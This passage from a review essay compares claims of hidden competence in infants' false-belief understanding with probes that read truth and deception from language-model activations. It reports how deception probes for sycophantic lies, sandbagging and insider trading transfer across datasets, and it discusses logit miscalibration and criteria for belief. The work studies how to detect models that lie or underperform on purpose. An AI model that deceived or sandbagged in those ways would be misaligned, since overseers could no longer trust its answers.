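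| Study | Test cases | AUC, trained on the same kind | AUC, trained on another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting among five cities | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Ying and colleagues | Sycophantic lies | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | HaluEval, a set of questions with passages and answers | 0.99 | 0.18 to 0.47, depending on the model |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Ten deception datasets | At least 0.993 on nine of them | 0.69 on average |
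| Yoo and Skapars | Sandbagging | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Six sets of lies and honest answers, Llama | 0.98 on average | 0.73 on average |

Something in the activations separates each kind of case, usually very well. The probes just do not find the same thing each time.

### One direction or several

A probe might fail to transfer even when a general signal exists, because the weights that best fit its training examples may rely on features specific to those examples. Ying and colleagues therefore trained a single probe on all their kinds of truth and lying, and it performed about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. They conclude that both general and specific truth directions exist.

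The success of a joint probe is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it seems. Suppose true and false statements of one kind differ along a direction a in the activations, and those of another kind differ along b, at right angles to a. A probe with the weights a + b separates the first kind by

(a + b)·a = a·a + b·a = a·a

because b·a is zero for directions at right angles. By the same calculation, it separates the second kind by b·b. One probe then works on both kinds although they have no signal in common. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves when they suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones.

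A better test is to train a probe on several kinds of case and try it on a kind it wasn't trained on. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues' probes transferred with an average AUC of 0.73 when trained on one dataset, and 0.85 when trained on all the datasets except the one tested. *The Confidence Manifold* also found that training on several datasets improved transfer, by 23 to 42 percentage points on two question sets for three of its models, though hardly at all for older GPT-2 models. These gains suggest that different kinds of case share something that a probe trained on only one of them tends to miss.

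Yoo and Skapars looked for the shared part directly. They broke the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and searched for a small set that transferred. With 8 to 15 components, a probe trained only on role-play reached 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and about 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the target datasets, so these scores are an upper limit on what someone without such examples could achieve. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, with no target data, the scores were 0.88 and 0.66.

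Natarajan and colleagues' probes can also be compared the way Kulke compared gaze tasks, by correlating their scores on the same responses. Six of the sixteen, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. Another group of six averaged 0.53, a group of three averaged 0.59, and the probe for counterfeiting did not belong to any group. The probes agreed far more than the gaze tasks did, but some agreement was to be expected because they shared the same facts, layer and training method and differed only in the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception has several forms and that companies should choose probes to suit the lies that worry them. They also accept that the probes partly pick up a shared signal of deceptive intent.

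Al Zami and colleagues separated two parts of a lie about one's own knowledge, knowing the answer and denying it. To measure the denial, they had each model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. This "persona" direction transferred better than ordinary probes on three of the four models but worse on Qwen. On the dataset about dangerous questions, it mainly tracked the wording of the replies, which is enough to do well there, since checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.92.

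For knowledge itself, they contrasted 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. They put the same denial after every question, so the wording of the reply could not reveal which kind of question it followed. They then tested both directions on replies that all read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

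| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.55 or lower | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemma | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The counts of 78 and 112 are for Llama. The researchers had to reconstruct comparable replies for Qwen and Gemma, and they had only 34 lies for Gemma. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of 1,000 random directions exceeded on the same replies. Random directions can score as high as 0.73 because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to honesty.

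By that standard, the knowledge direction worked on Llama and Mistral, barely worked on Qwen and failed on Gemma. Differences between the questions could still explain some of its success. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing for hidden knowledge, because the replies are identical and only the question and the model's state can distinguish them. It also gives a reason to doubt that every lie detector will agree with every truth probe. Knowing an answer and playing a deceptive character may put a model in quite different states, and a lie can involve both.

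### GPT-4o's predictions and explanations

Researchers can also check agreement using a model's answers alone. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, asked whether GPT-4o's predictions of what people will do fit its own judgements of what they think and want. They tested the May 2024 version in November 2024, and much more capable models have appeared since.

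In the first scenario, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Given what was in the containers, what Jason believed was in them and which fruit he liked, GPT-4o predicted which container he would open. Across all 243 combinations, its predictions matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they matched simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or effort.

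The second scenario had the same logic. Someone at a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, with beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. If GPT-4o used one general understanding of minds, its answers in the two scenarios should have corresponded closely. The correlation between scenarios was 0.48 when the model predicted actions. When the model inferred beliefs and desires from an action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

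The most direct test of agreement compared GPT-4o's answers within the same scenario. Suppose GPT-4o reads that Jason walked past the box to the basket, and infers that he thinks the box holds only fruit he dislikes. Given that belief and dislike, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. Muchovej and colleagues checked this in two ways. The stricter check used Bayes' rule to derive the mental states implied by GPT-4o's predictions, then compared them with the ones it inferred. The more lenient check tested only whether an inferred mental state would lead GPT-4o to predict the action it was meant to explain. In both scenarios, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement the researchers expected.

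They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated and that it has no theory of mind. The first conclusion is too strong, because the predictions and inferences do partly agree. The second assumes that anyone with a theory of mind would be almost perfectly consistent, but the study does not report how consistent people are on the same questions. Comparing people with a current model would be fairly easy, because the full set has 477 questions per scenario.

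## Performance limits and answers that fail despite knowledge

The fourth premise of the argument for hidden competence is that wrong answers result from limits on performance, not from missing competence. Anyone defending it has to name the obstacle that keeps a child who understands false beliefs from saying that Maxi will look in the cupboard. Psychologists have proposed several obstacles and tested some by changing the task to see whether children's answers improve. Researchers can do the same with language models, and they have located and measured the obstacle in one small model.

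### Three demands in one question

Scott and Baillargeon (2017), in *Early False-Belief Understanding*, argue that infants and four-year-olds have the same understanding of false beliefs, and that explicit tasks add difficulties unrelated to it. To say where Maxi will look, a child has to do three things more or less at once:

- keep Maxi's belief in mind while the story goes on (false-belief representation)
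- understand the question, remember it and produce an answer (response generation)
- suppress the answer that comes to mind first, which is the chocolate's real location (inhibitory control).

The need for inhibitory control would explain why young children score below chance. The question makes them think of where the chocolate really is, and a child who cannot suppress that thought says "the drawer". Supporters of this view disagree about why the real location is tempting. Some think children assume by default that people's beliefs are true. Others think children misunderstand the question as asking where Maxi should look, or as inviting them to help him find the chocolate.

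Children with better inhibitory control, measured for instance by whether they can say "day" when shown a picture of the moon, tend to do better on explicit false-belief tasks. This may be because inhibitory control helps them express an understanding they already have, or because they need it to acquire that understanding.

In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) followed 258 children aged three to five over several months. At the first test, inhibitory control, vocabulary and understanding of clauses such as "that she baked the bread" all contributed to success. By the last test, understanding these clauses made the main direct contribution. De Villiers and de Villiers argue that the clauses give children a way to represent a false statement as someone else's view. Understanding them would then be part of the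 ability to reason about false beliefs, rather than a separate demand that keeps children from showing it.

De Villiers and de Villiers also describe an error that resembles the one about Maxi. A woman says she has found her slipper, but it is really a mouse. When an experimenter asks what the woman said she found, three-year-olds answer "mouse", although they only have to repeat what they heard. De Villiers and de Villiers conclude that the children have not yet mastered the grammar, though the pull of reality could also explain the error, as Scott and Baillargeon argue it does in false-belief tasks.

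Reducing a task demand is a more direct test of whether it causes failure than correlating it with success. Researchers have asked where the character will look first, had children help to deceive the character, or removed the object so that there is no real location to point to. Children between three and a half and four often succeed on these versions. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021) reports that younger children pass as often as older ones if they do not have to set aside their own knowledge. But children of three and under usually improve only to chance level on the easier versions. Critics therefore argue that easier tasks help only children who are about to acquire the concept.

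### Emma's apple

In *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task...*, Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) tried to get toddlers to score above chance by reducing two demands together. Children aged 28 to 36 months heard a picture-book story about Emma, who leaves her apple in one of two containers and goes out to play. Her brother takes the apple away, and Emma comes back. The experimenter then asked the children where she would look for it.

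Taking the apple away reduced the need for inhibitory control. To help children produce an answer, the experimenter also asked practice questions during the story. In one, children saw an apple and a banana, and the experimenter asked, "Where is Emma's apple?" The team then varied the amount of practice and, in a final experiment, had the brother move the apple to the other container.

| What happened to the apple | Practice questions | Children who pointed to where Emma had left it |
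|---|---|---|
| Taken away | Two, each with two pictures | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Taken away | Two, each with one picture | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Taken away | One | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Taken away | None | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Moved to the other container | Two, each with two pictures | 7 of 32 (22%) |

As the account predicted, success was above chance when both demands were low, at chance when only the inhibition demand was low, and below chance when the apple was still in the scene. The difference between the first and last rows is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that practice matters is weaker, because chance would produce a gap as large as 25 versus 19 about 18% of the time.

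A simpler rule, that the child points to where the apple is or last was, fits the first and last rows equally well. Following it gives the right answer when the brother takes the apple away, because he takes it from the container where Emma left it, but the wrong answer when he moves it to the other container. Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger (2017), in *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, challenged the processing-demand account. Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age*, summarise the objection that practice with factual "where" questions may prompt toddlers to point to the apple's last location.

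Scott and colleagues replied that the practice questions made this reading unlikely, because there were two, each with two alternatives. They later got a similar result with a false belief about what an object was. This is a stronger reply, because the rule about locations does not obviously apply. A direct test would have the brother put the apple in the other container before taking it away, as the puppet did with the ball in False Belief 2. Emma would then believe the apple was in one container when it had last been in the other.

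Unlike the results from the two-window films, the main result has replicated in an independent laboratory in Munich, where 74% of 58 children aged 33 months pointed to the correct container. But only 5% of the same children were fully competent on another explicit false-belief task, so either the second task was much harder for unrelated reasons or children can pass the first without understanding false beliefs.

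Sodian and colleagues tested 75 children from this project again at 52 months. Those who had done well on the apple task at 33 months tended to be better at predicting what someone would think was in a misleading sweet tube, even when the researchers controlled for language ability and inhibitory control. The apple task did not predict success on a task about an object's location, although it is also about a location. A shared habit of pointing to places should have produced the opposite pattern. But the researchers had said that if children's understanding of belief is continuous, the apple task should predict success on both later tasks.

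Scott and Baillargeon apply the same reasoning to silent measures. In *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, three-year-olds with low verbal ability looked more at the wrong picture when the story's wording was ambiguous. Extending the account to silent measures makes it more general but harder to refute, because researchers can attribute any success to low demands and any failure to high ones. The account is most convincing where researchers measured or changed the demand before knowing the result.

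### Four-year-olds who fail true-belief tasks

Children's failure on true-belief tasks is another puzzle on which researchers can compare a performance account with a rival. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate from the cupboard to the drawer, then goes out and comes back. He has a true belief, so he should look in the drawer, and children under four usually say he will. At around four, when children begin to pass false-belief tasks, they begin to fail this one and say that Maxi will look in the cupboard. They do not reliably answer correctly again until they are eight to ten.

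The psychologist William Fabricius concludes that four- and five-year-olds do not yet understand beliefs and rely on a simpler rule, which he calls perceptual access reasoning. They assume that someone who sees a thing knows about it and acts correctly, while someone who does not see it does not know and acts incorrectly. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* explains how this rule produces the right answer in a false-belief task. Maxi did not see the chocolate move, so the child expects him to look in the wrong place, which must be the cupboard because there are only two hiding places. In the true-belief task, Maxi comes back and cannot see into the drawer, so the child again expects him to look in the wrong place.

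Children who use the rule can tell that Maxi will make a mistake, but not which one. With three hiding places, they should therefore sometimes choose a place where the chocolate has never been. *Perceptual access reasoning* cites evidence that four- and five-year-olds often do this. If Fabricius is right, even correct answers on the standard explicit task, the benchmark for the infant studies, do not show an understanding of belief.

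The rival explanation is that the question confuses children. Everyone, including Maxi, has seen the chocolate move, so asking where he will look seems pointless. Children old enough to think about why people ask questions may conclude that they have missed something. In earlier experiments, children did much better when the experimenter introduced the question as "a baby question", or when the task had no spoken question.

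Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. In their animated stories, a cat sees a flower move from one box to another. They varied two things independently:

- *Cues for Fabricius's rule.* In half the versions, the cat left and returned after seeing the flower move, nobody reminded the child that the cat had seen it, and the experimenter asked where the cat would look first. The other half lacked these features.
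- *The point of the question.* In half the versions, a cow also appeared and did not see the flower move. The experimenter asked about both animals, so there was an obvious reason to ask what the cat would do.

The main analysis used the 117 children who had first passed an ordinary false-belief task. When the cat left and returned and there was no cow, they answered 20% of the true-belief questions correctly. Removing the cues for Fabricius's rule raised their scores above chance, and so did adding the cow. Each explanation therefore correctly predicted that its own change would help.

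The explanations make different predictions for the version in which the cat left and returned but the cow was there too. A child using Fabricius's rule would expect both animals to get it wrong, and so would be right about the cow and wrong about the cat. A child who always names the flower's real location would do the reverse. But children answered both questions correctly far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Success on the two questions was also positively correlated (r = 0.62 in the first trial and 0.44 in the second), whereas these rules predict that children who get one right will get the other wrong.

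This is good evidence against the strict form of Fabricius's rule. But children could also get both answers right by using a looser rule, that an animal that saw the flower move will find it and one that didn't will fail. The cow might help children make that comparison without giving them a concept of belief.

### The exchange with Fabricius

*More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) quotes results from Fabricius's 2026 reanalysis of these data. In the disputed version, children aged about seven and a half averaged 0.90, but those aged about four and a half averaged 0.55, which did not differ from chance. The group's success might therefore have come from the older children, who do understand belief according to Fabricius's theory.

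Rakoczy and Schidelko answered that this analysis included children who had failed the first false-belief task. The puzzle concerns children who pass that task and then fail the true-belief one. They report that among children who passed the false-belief task, every age group answered correctly at least 75% of the time in the disputed version.

They are right about which children matter, but they have little evidence on age. The study had only about ten children of each age in each version, and fewer when those who failed the first task are excluded. The original paper had also included those children when it analysed how often children got both questions right. Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge that their analyses of the disputed version were exploratory, because their preregistration had not made that version's importance clear.

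The two explanations also differ in how easily they can be refuted. Fabricius claims that young children cannot solve certain tasks at all, so a single clear success would refute his theory. Schidelko and Rakoczy say that confusing questions are one obstacle among possibly many, so when removing the cues for Fabricius's rule also helped, they could count those cues as another obstacle. In a reply to earlier critics, published by Monograph Matters (2022), Fabricius noted that their alternative explanations generally appealed to greater performance demands in the tasks where his theory predicts failure. Unless researchers test each added obstacle separately, they cannot disprove the claim that children have the underlying competence.

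Even if Schidelko and Rakoczy are right, their result is evidence that children understand belief at four, not that infants do. Rakoczy himself defends the view that this understanding emerges at about four.

### Task demands in language models

Hu and Frank (2024) brought this debate to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They compared two ways of testing the same ability, one of which adds unrelated demands. To test grammar, for instance, they could ask a model which of two sentences is more grammatical, or check which sentence it assigns the higher probability. The first method requires the model to interpret a question about language and answer with a number.

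The researchers also compared writing an answer with choosing between fixed options. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A model might write the tempting answer, that the coat costs $3, yet assign a higher probability to the correct answer, $1.50, when the researchers compare the two directly.

Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Hu and Frank stress that a small language model is not a model of a young child. The models tested are now old, but the method is still useful because it predicts which models will benefit most from an easier test. It does not identify what goes wrong inside a particular model, since two tests can differ in several ways.

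### A cut-off in the wrong place

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions about logical conclusions, and Villuri and colleagues traced this failure to how the model turned its logits into an answer. Its logit margin ranked the conclusions almost as well as a probe did (an AUC of 0.887 against 0.964), so most of the information was still present at the last step before the answer.

An invented example shows how a YES or NO answer can lose information contained in the margin. Suppose the margins average 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.75. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above 0, so it always answers YES and gets half the questions right. With a cut-off of 5, halfway between the two averages, it would get about 91% right. The AUC is 0.97 with either cut-off.

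Villuri and colleagues measure how far the margins are from the cut-off by dividing their average by their standard deviation:

offset = mean(m) / SD(m)

In the invented example, the margins average 5 and have an overall standard deviation of 1.25, so the offset is 4. The real model's offset was 4.6. A single new cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and it was about 2.93 whichever argument structures the researchers fitted it on.

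To check whether the labelled examples used to fit the cut-off had supplied the answers, Villuri and colleagues also placed it at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Accuracy was again 81%. This is about the most any cut-off could achieve with the model's ranking. If the margins form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 implies a best possible accuracy of about 80%.

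The model's ranking also depended on more than how plausible a conclusion sounded. Some invalid conclusions used the same words as a valid one but swapped the roles of two things. The probe scored 0.915 on these when the model had read the premises and 0.592 when it had not. The probe's score was close to chance in the first few layers and rose through the middle of the network, as one would expect if the model were computing the answer.

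### Worked examples and different wordings

Prompts for language models often include a few solved examples. With four examples, the model's accuracy rose to about 81%, almost exactly what the new cut-off achieved. Villuri and colleagues measured the margins on the same questions with and without the examples. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore mostly shifted the margins so that they fell on either side of the cut-off. They also changed some individual judgements, since the ranking of questions by margin was similar but not identical with and without them (a rank correlation of 0.79).

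Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised its accuracy to 90%. No cut-off applied to the original margins could reach that accuracy, so written reasoning probably adds new computation. A correct answer reached this way is therefore weaker evidence that the model already knew it.

The offset also explained why accuracy varied with wording. The team tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and orders of options, 90 combinations in all. Accuracy fell as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUC of the margins changed much less. A cut-off fitted to one phrasing worked only partly on others, so this performance limit depends on both the model and the prompt.

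In 30 further combinations, the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but with the letters reversed. No new cut-off can correct this, because the problem is the link between the judgement and the letter.

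### Larger models

The probe's advantage shrank in larger models of the same family. The differences in the third row come from unrounded scores.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
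| Accuracy, margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one when it replied freely, for a different reason. Its margins were well placed, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers limited it to those two words, it did slightly better than the middle model.

The probe's remaining advantage is small but probably real. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 52 of them. These 52 are better candidates for hidden knowledge than anything a new cut-off could recover, but because the probe has its own training, it could also be correcting the model's mistakes with patterns the model does not use.

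The smallest model's margins were already too high before it had any chat training, with an offset of 2.6, while the 4-billion-parameter model's margins were already well placed. This suggests that the smallest model's habit of saying YES did not originate in training to be agreeable.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model answers no better than chance. Comparing the margin with a probe shows which one applies.

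| Regime | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the cut-off |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Using the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing that reads out an existing verdict |

The smallest model was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, with a little concealed knowledge. "Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing more, so a nonlinear signal could still exist.

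Miscalibration cannot explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how a model ranks answers to the same question, and moving a cut-off does not change that ranking. Villuri and colleagues' finding from one kind of task is therefore not a general explanation of hidden knowledge.

Their maze task shows that the comparison can also give a null result. The smallest model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe had 0.58, so both were barely better than chance at separating the YES cases from the NO cases. By the same bell-curve calculation, the best cut-off on the margin would get only about 53% right.

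On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the margin missed more than half of what the probe detected above chance. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output. That conclusion fits the logic task much better than these short mazes. The mazes are also the task on which the probe could not rely on how plausible a statement sounded. But the signal is weak and comes from a very small model. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the margin reached 0.80, and a new cut-off raised accuracy from 53% to 71%.

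All the models in the study have eight billion parameters or fewer, and both tasks are artificial and in English. The researchers changed the cut-off outside the model and the examples in the prompt, which shows how to recover the answers. They did not test whether changing the activations would change the answers, so the study does not show which part of the network makes the margins too high.

### Removing the obstacle

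The claim that a performance limit hides a model's knowledge is credible when it identifies the obstacle and removing that obstacle restores the correct answers. The explanation for the smallest Qwen model's logic answers meets this standard unusually well. The obstacle was a bias toward YES of 4.6 standard deviations, which explains why every error was a YES. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO to the median restored most of the correct answers without adding information about which conclusions were valid. The long mazes served as a negative control. The model again said YES to everything, but its margins contained almost no information about the correct answers, so a new cut-off could recover very few of them.

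Like the two practice questions about Emma's belongings, the four worked examples in the model's prompt gave practice with the form of the task before the test. But Villuri and colleagues could check that the model's margins separated valid from invalid conclusions before it saw any examples. Setoh and colleagues had no such measure of what a toddler expected before the practice, so the practice might have removed an obstacle or prompted the child to point to the apple's last location.

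A silent measure could fill that gap if it were reliable for each child. Researchers could record where toddlers expect Emma to look, then give them the practice questions and test whether those whose expectations were correct benefited most. The gaze measures available so far are too erratic for this. In addition, the youngest children in the apple study were 28 months old, more than a year older than the infants in the watermelon experiment.

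## Belief, simpler states and use

A signal can be repeatable and free of confounds and still reflect something simpler than a belief. For infants, the last premise of the argument for hidden competence makes two claims. The first is that the infant represents what the woman believes about the toy, not some simpler fact about her. The second is that the infant's own state works like a belief, which people can use in reasoning and action, rather than merely prompting a longer look. A truth probe of a language model involves only the second claim, applied to the model's own state. Both claims apply when a model reads a story about what someone believes.

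### Simpler states that predict the same looks

The simplest alternative is that infants follow a behaviour rule. In 2005, Josef Perner and the psychologist Ted Ruffman suggested that infants may have learned, from watching people, that people search for a thing where they last saw it. Onishi and Baillargeon had mentioned this rule, which an infant can follow without thinking about anyone's mind. Defenders of this account can add a new rule after every new result, so it is testable only if they specify in advance which situations infants have had a chance to learn from.

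Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed a richer state in 2009, which they call registration. A person registers an object at a place by encountering it there, and then acts as if it is there until they encounter it somewhere else. A registration can be out of date, so an infant who tracks registrations will correctly expect Maxi to go to the cupboard. But registration leaves out how the person thinks of the object:

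if A registers x at place L, and x is the same thing as y, then A registers y at L

This does not hold for belief. Someone who sees Clark Kent walk into a phone box believes that Clark Kent is in there, but may not believe that Superman is. In Apperly and Butterfill's view, people have a fast system for tracking registrations from infancy and later develop a slower, more flexible one for reasoning about beliefs.

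An infant might also notice only whether the woman saw the toy move. That would fit the equal looking times that Powell and colleagues found. But if infants expect ignorant people to get things wrong, as Fabricius proposes for four-year-olds, their looking will match that of infants who understand false beliefs, as long as there are only two boxes.

In their altercentric account, Victoria Southgate and Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann propose that young infants remember events better if someone else was watching too. If a toy moves while the woman is away, the infant may fail to update its memory and go on expecting the toy in the old place. The infant would then predict her reach correctly because it shares her mistake.

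Each account differs from full belief understanding in a different kind of case:

| Simpler state | Test case | Prediction from the simpler state | Prediction from belief understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule | A person's view is blocked in a way infants have never watched anyone deal with | No particular expectation | The person acts on what they could see |
| Registration | A person does not realise that two appearances belong to one object | The person acts as if they knew | The person acts on the mistaken identity |
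| Ignorance leads to error | Three boxes instead of two | The person goes to either of the wrong boxes | The person goes to the box where they last saw the toy |
| Altercentric memory | The toy reappears where it really is | The infant is surprised | The infant is not surprised |

The evidence on registration is mixed. Low and Watts reported that even adults' glances did not track a false belief about an object's identity. Scott and Baillargeon had reported in 2009 that 18-month-olds do take such a mistake into account, in a task with two toy penguins that could look alike. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues cite a later study in which adults were asked to explain the penguin scenes. Even the adults who expected the actor's choice explained it by the kinds of object present rather than by the actor's belief about a particular object's identity. Infants could therefore pass this task without understanding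 mistaken identity.

### Memory errors at nine months

Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, tested the altercentric account directly by showing infants where the object really was. They analysed data from 97 infants of about nine months and 79 of about 18 months. In their animated films, an object moved into one hiding place while an agent watched, then moved to a second. In the false-belief films, a curtain hid the agent during the second move. In the true-belief films, she followed the second move with her eyes, and the curtain fell and rose afterwards.

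In one block of trials, the object then came out of either its real hiding place or, impossibly, the first one. In the other block, the agent reached for one of the two places. The researchers measured how much the infants' pupils widened over the next five seconds, as a sign of surprise.

Nine-month-olds who had seen the false-belief films were more surprised by the possible outcome than by the impossible one. Their pupils widened by 1.5% on average when the object came out of its real hiding place, and by 0.1% when it came out of the place where the agent had last seen it. The difference is about half a standard deviation, with a Bayes factor of 16. Full belief understanding does not predict this, because an infant who understands that the agent is wrong has to know where the object really is.

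Heyes also proposes that infants misremember, because they are distracted, but her account fits these films poorly. In the true-belief films, the curtain fell and rose after the object had moved, so it should have disrupted memory of the move at least as much as in the false-belief films, yet infants did not make the error. A simpler reading is that infants remember what another person's gaze has drawn their attention to, without representing what that person has seen.

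The results from the true-belief films were also hard to explain on the altercentric account. The infants had watched the second move together with the agent, so they should have remembered it well and been surprised by the impossible outcome, but they showed no surprise on average over the five seconds. After seeing the results, Tebbe and colleagues suggested that nine-month-olds keep track of an object mainly when someone is about to act on it. Consistent with this, infants in the reaching block were briefly surprised when an agent who knew where the object was reached for the empty place. An earlier study of eight-month-olds used a different measure, looking time, and also found an error for false beliefs and no clear memory for true ones.

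At 18 months, infants no longer made this error. Before the object reappeared, they looked mainly at its real location, with an average difference score of 0.41 whatever the agent believed. The pupil results were less clear. In the false-belief films, the infants' pupils widened more at the impossible outcome for about 0.7 seconds, but over the full five seconds there was moderate evidence against any difference.

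The memory error also did not help infants predict what the agent would do, although the theory says that is its purpose. Pupil responses gave no sign that either age group expected an agent with a false belief to reach for a particular place, and an infant's memory error did not predict its response in the reaching block. The 18-month-olds again looked at the object's real location before the reach. Tebbe and colleagues take this to mean that the infants expected the agent to search there. But the infants had also looked there when nobody was about to reach, so they may just have been looking at where the object was.

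If the error disappears by 18 months, it cannot explain the positive results that other researchers reported at 18 and 25 months. It could still explain results in younger infants, although the films provided no evidence that the error guides their predictions.

### Helping an adult with the wrong box

A state that affects only where an infant looks is a poor candidate for belief, because people use beliefs to decide what to do. In 2009, David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello therefore tested whether 18-month-olds would take an adult's false belief into account when helping him. The adult put a toy in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other, either while he was away or while he watched. The adult then tried and failed to open the first box.

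The right way to help depends on what the adult believes. If he did not see the toy being moved, he probably wants the toy, and the child should fetch it from the other box. If he saw the move, he must want the first box for some other reason, and the child should help him open it. Buttelmann and colleagues reported that infants chose correctly more often than chance in both conditions.

Poulin-Dubois and colleagues describe three later studies that partly replicated this. Children behaved differently in the two conditions, but they did not perform above chance within each one. This result fits an understanding of belief, but also a simpler understanding of ignorance. A child who noticed only that the adult missed the move might bring him the toy because he does not know where it is, without working out that he thinks it is in the first box.

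The failed replication that placed the boxes close to the children was larger than the original, with 41 children in its false-belief condition compared with 25. The original study also excluded 54% of its children, or 40% if those who helped after a parent prompted them are counted as included.

The task also has a confound. In the false-belief condition the adult showed interest in the toy throughout, but in the true-belief condition he seemed indifferent as he watched it being moved to the other box. Children might have brought him the toy because he seemed to want it. Priewasser and colleagues tested this in 2018 by adding a third box, which the adult tried to open instead. If he had been acting on his false belief, he would have gone to the first box, so that belief could not explain why he tried the third. The children's helping still differed between conditions, as in the original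 study. Baillargeon and her co-authors objected that three boxes make the task harder. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues replied that a harder task should have weakened the effect, yet it was strong.

The three-box result does not show which simpler explanation is right. A child who sees someone try a box that never held the toy may conclude that the person wants the toy and doesn't know where it is. The child would then be using both the person's interest and ignorance.

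Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra's 2010 interactive task avoids the difference in motivation. An adult puts one object in each of two boxes, and someone swaps them while the adult is either present or absent. The adult then points at a box and asks for "it". An adult who missed the swap must mean the object that is now in the other box. Infants in the original study tended to choose accordingly, but Poulin-Dubois and colleagues report that the replications have been consistently negative. ManyBabies 2 did not find the predicted difference in toddlers' looking even between knowledgeable and ignorant agents, so there is no firm evidence from gaze that toddlers track a simpler state either.

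### Four criteria for a belief in a model

Even if infants represent other people's beliefs, the state that does so may not itself be a belief. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from states that carry information within a narrow process. For example, to tell "b" from "p", a listener's brain tracks a delay of a few hundredths of a second between the opening of the lips and the start of the voice. The listener cannot report this delay, draw conclusions from it or use it to plan. An infant might track someone's false belief in a similarly limited way. Critics of Scott and Baillargeon's view therefore argue that a state must connect with reasoning and action to count as a belief.

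Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a more exact test for language models. They look for an internal way of marking sentences as true or false that the model uses in working out what to write. Such a representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* It is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs.
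- *Coherence.* It is consistent across related sentences. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Rewording a sentence should change nothing, and the representation should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and people.
- *Use.* The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

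Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes met the first criterion but not the second. Their accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated statements, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

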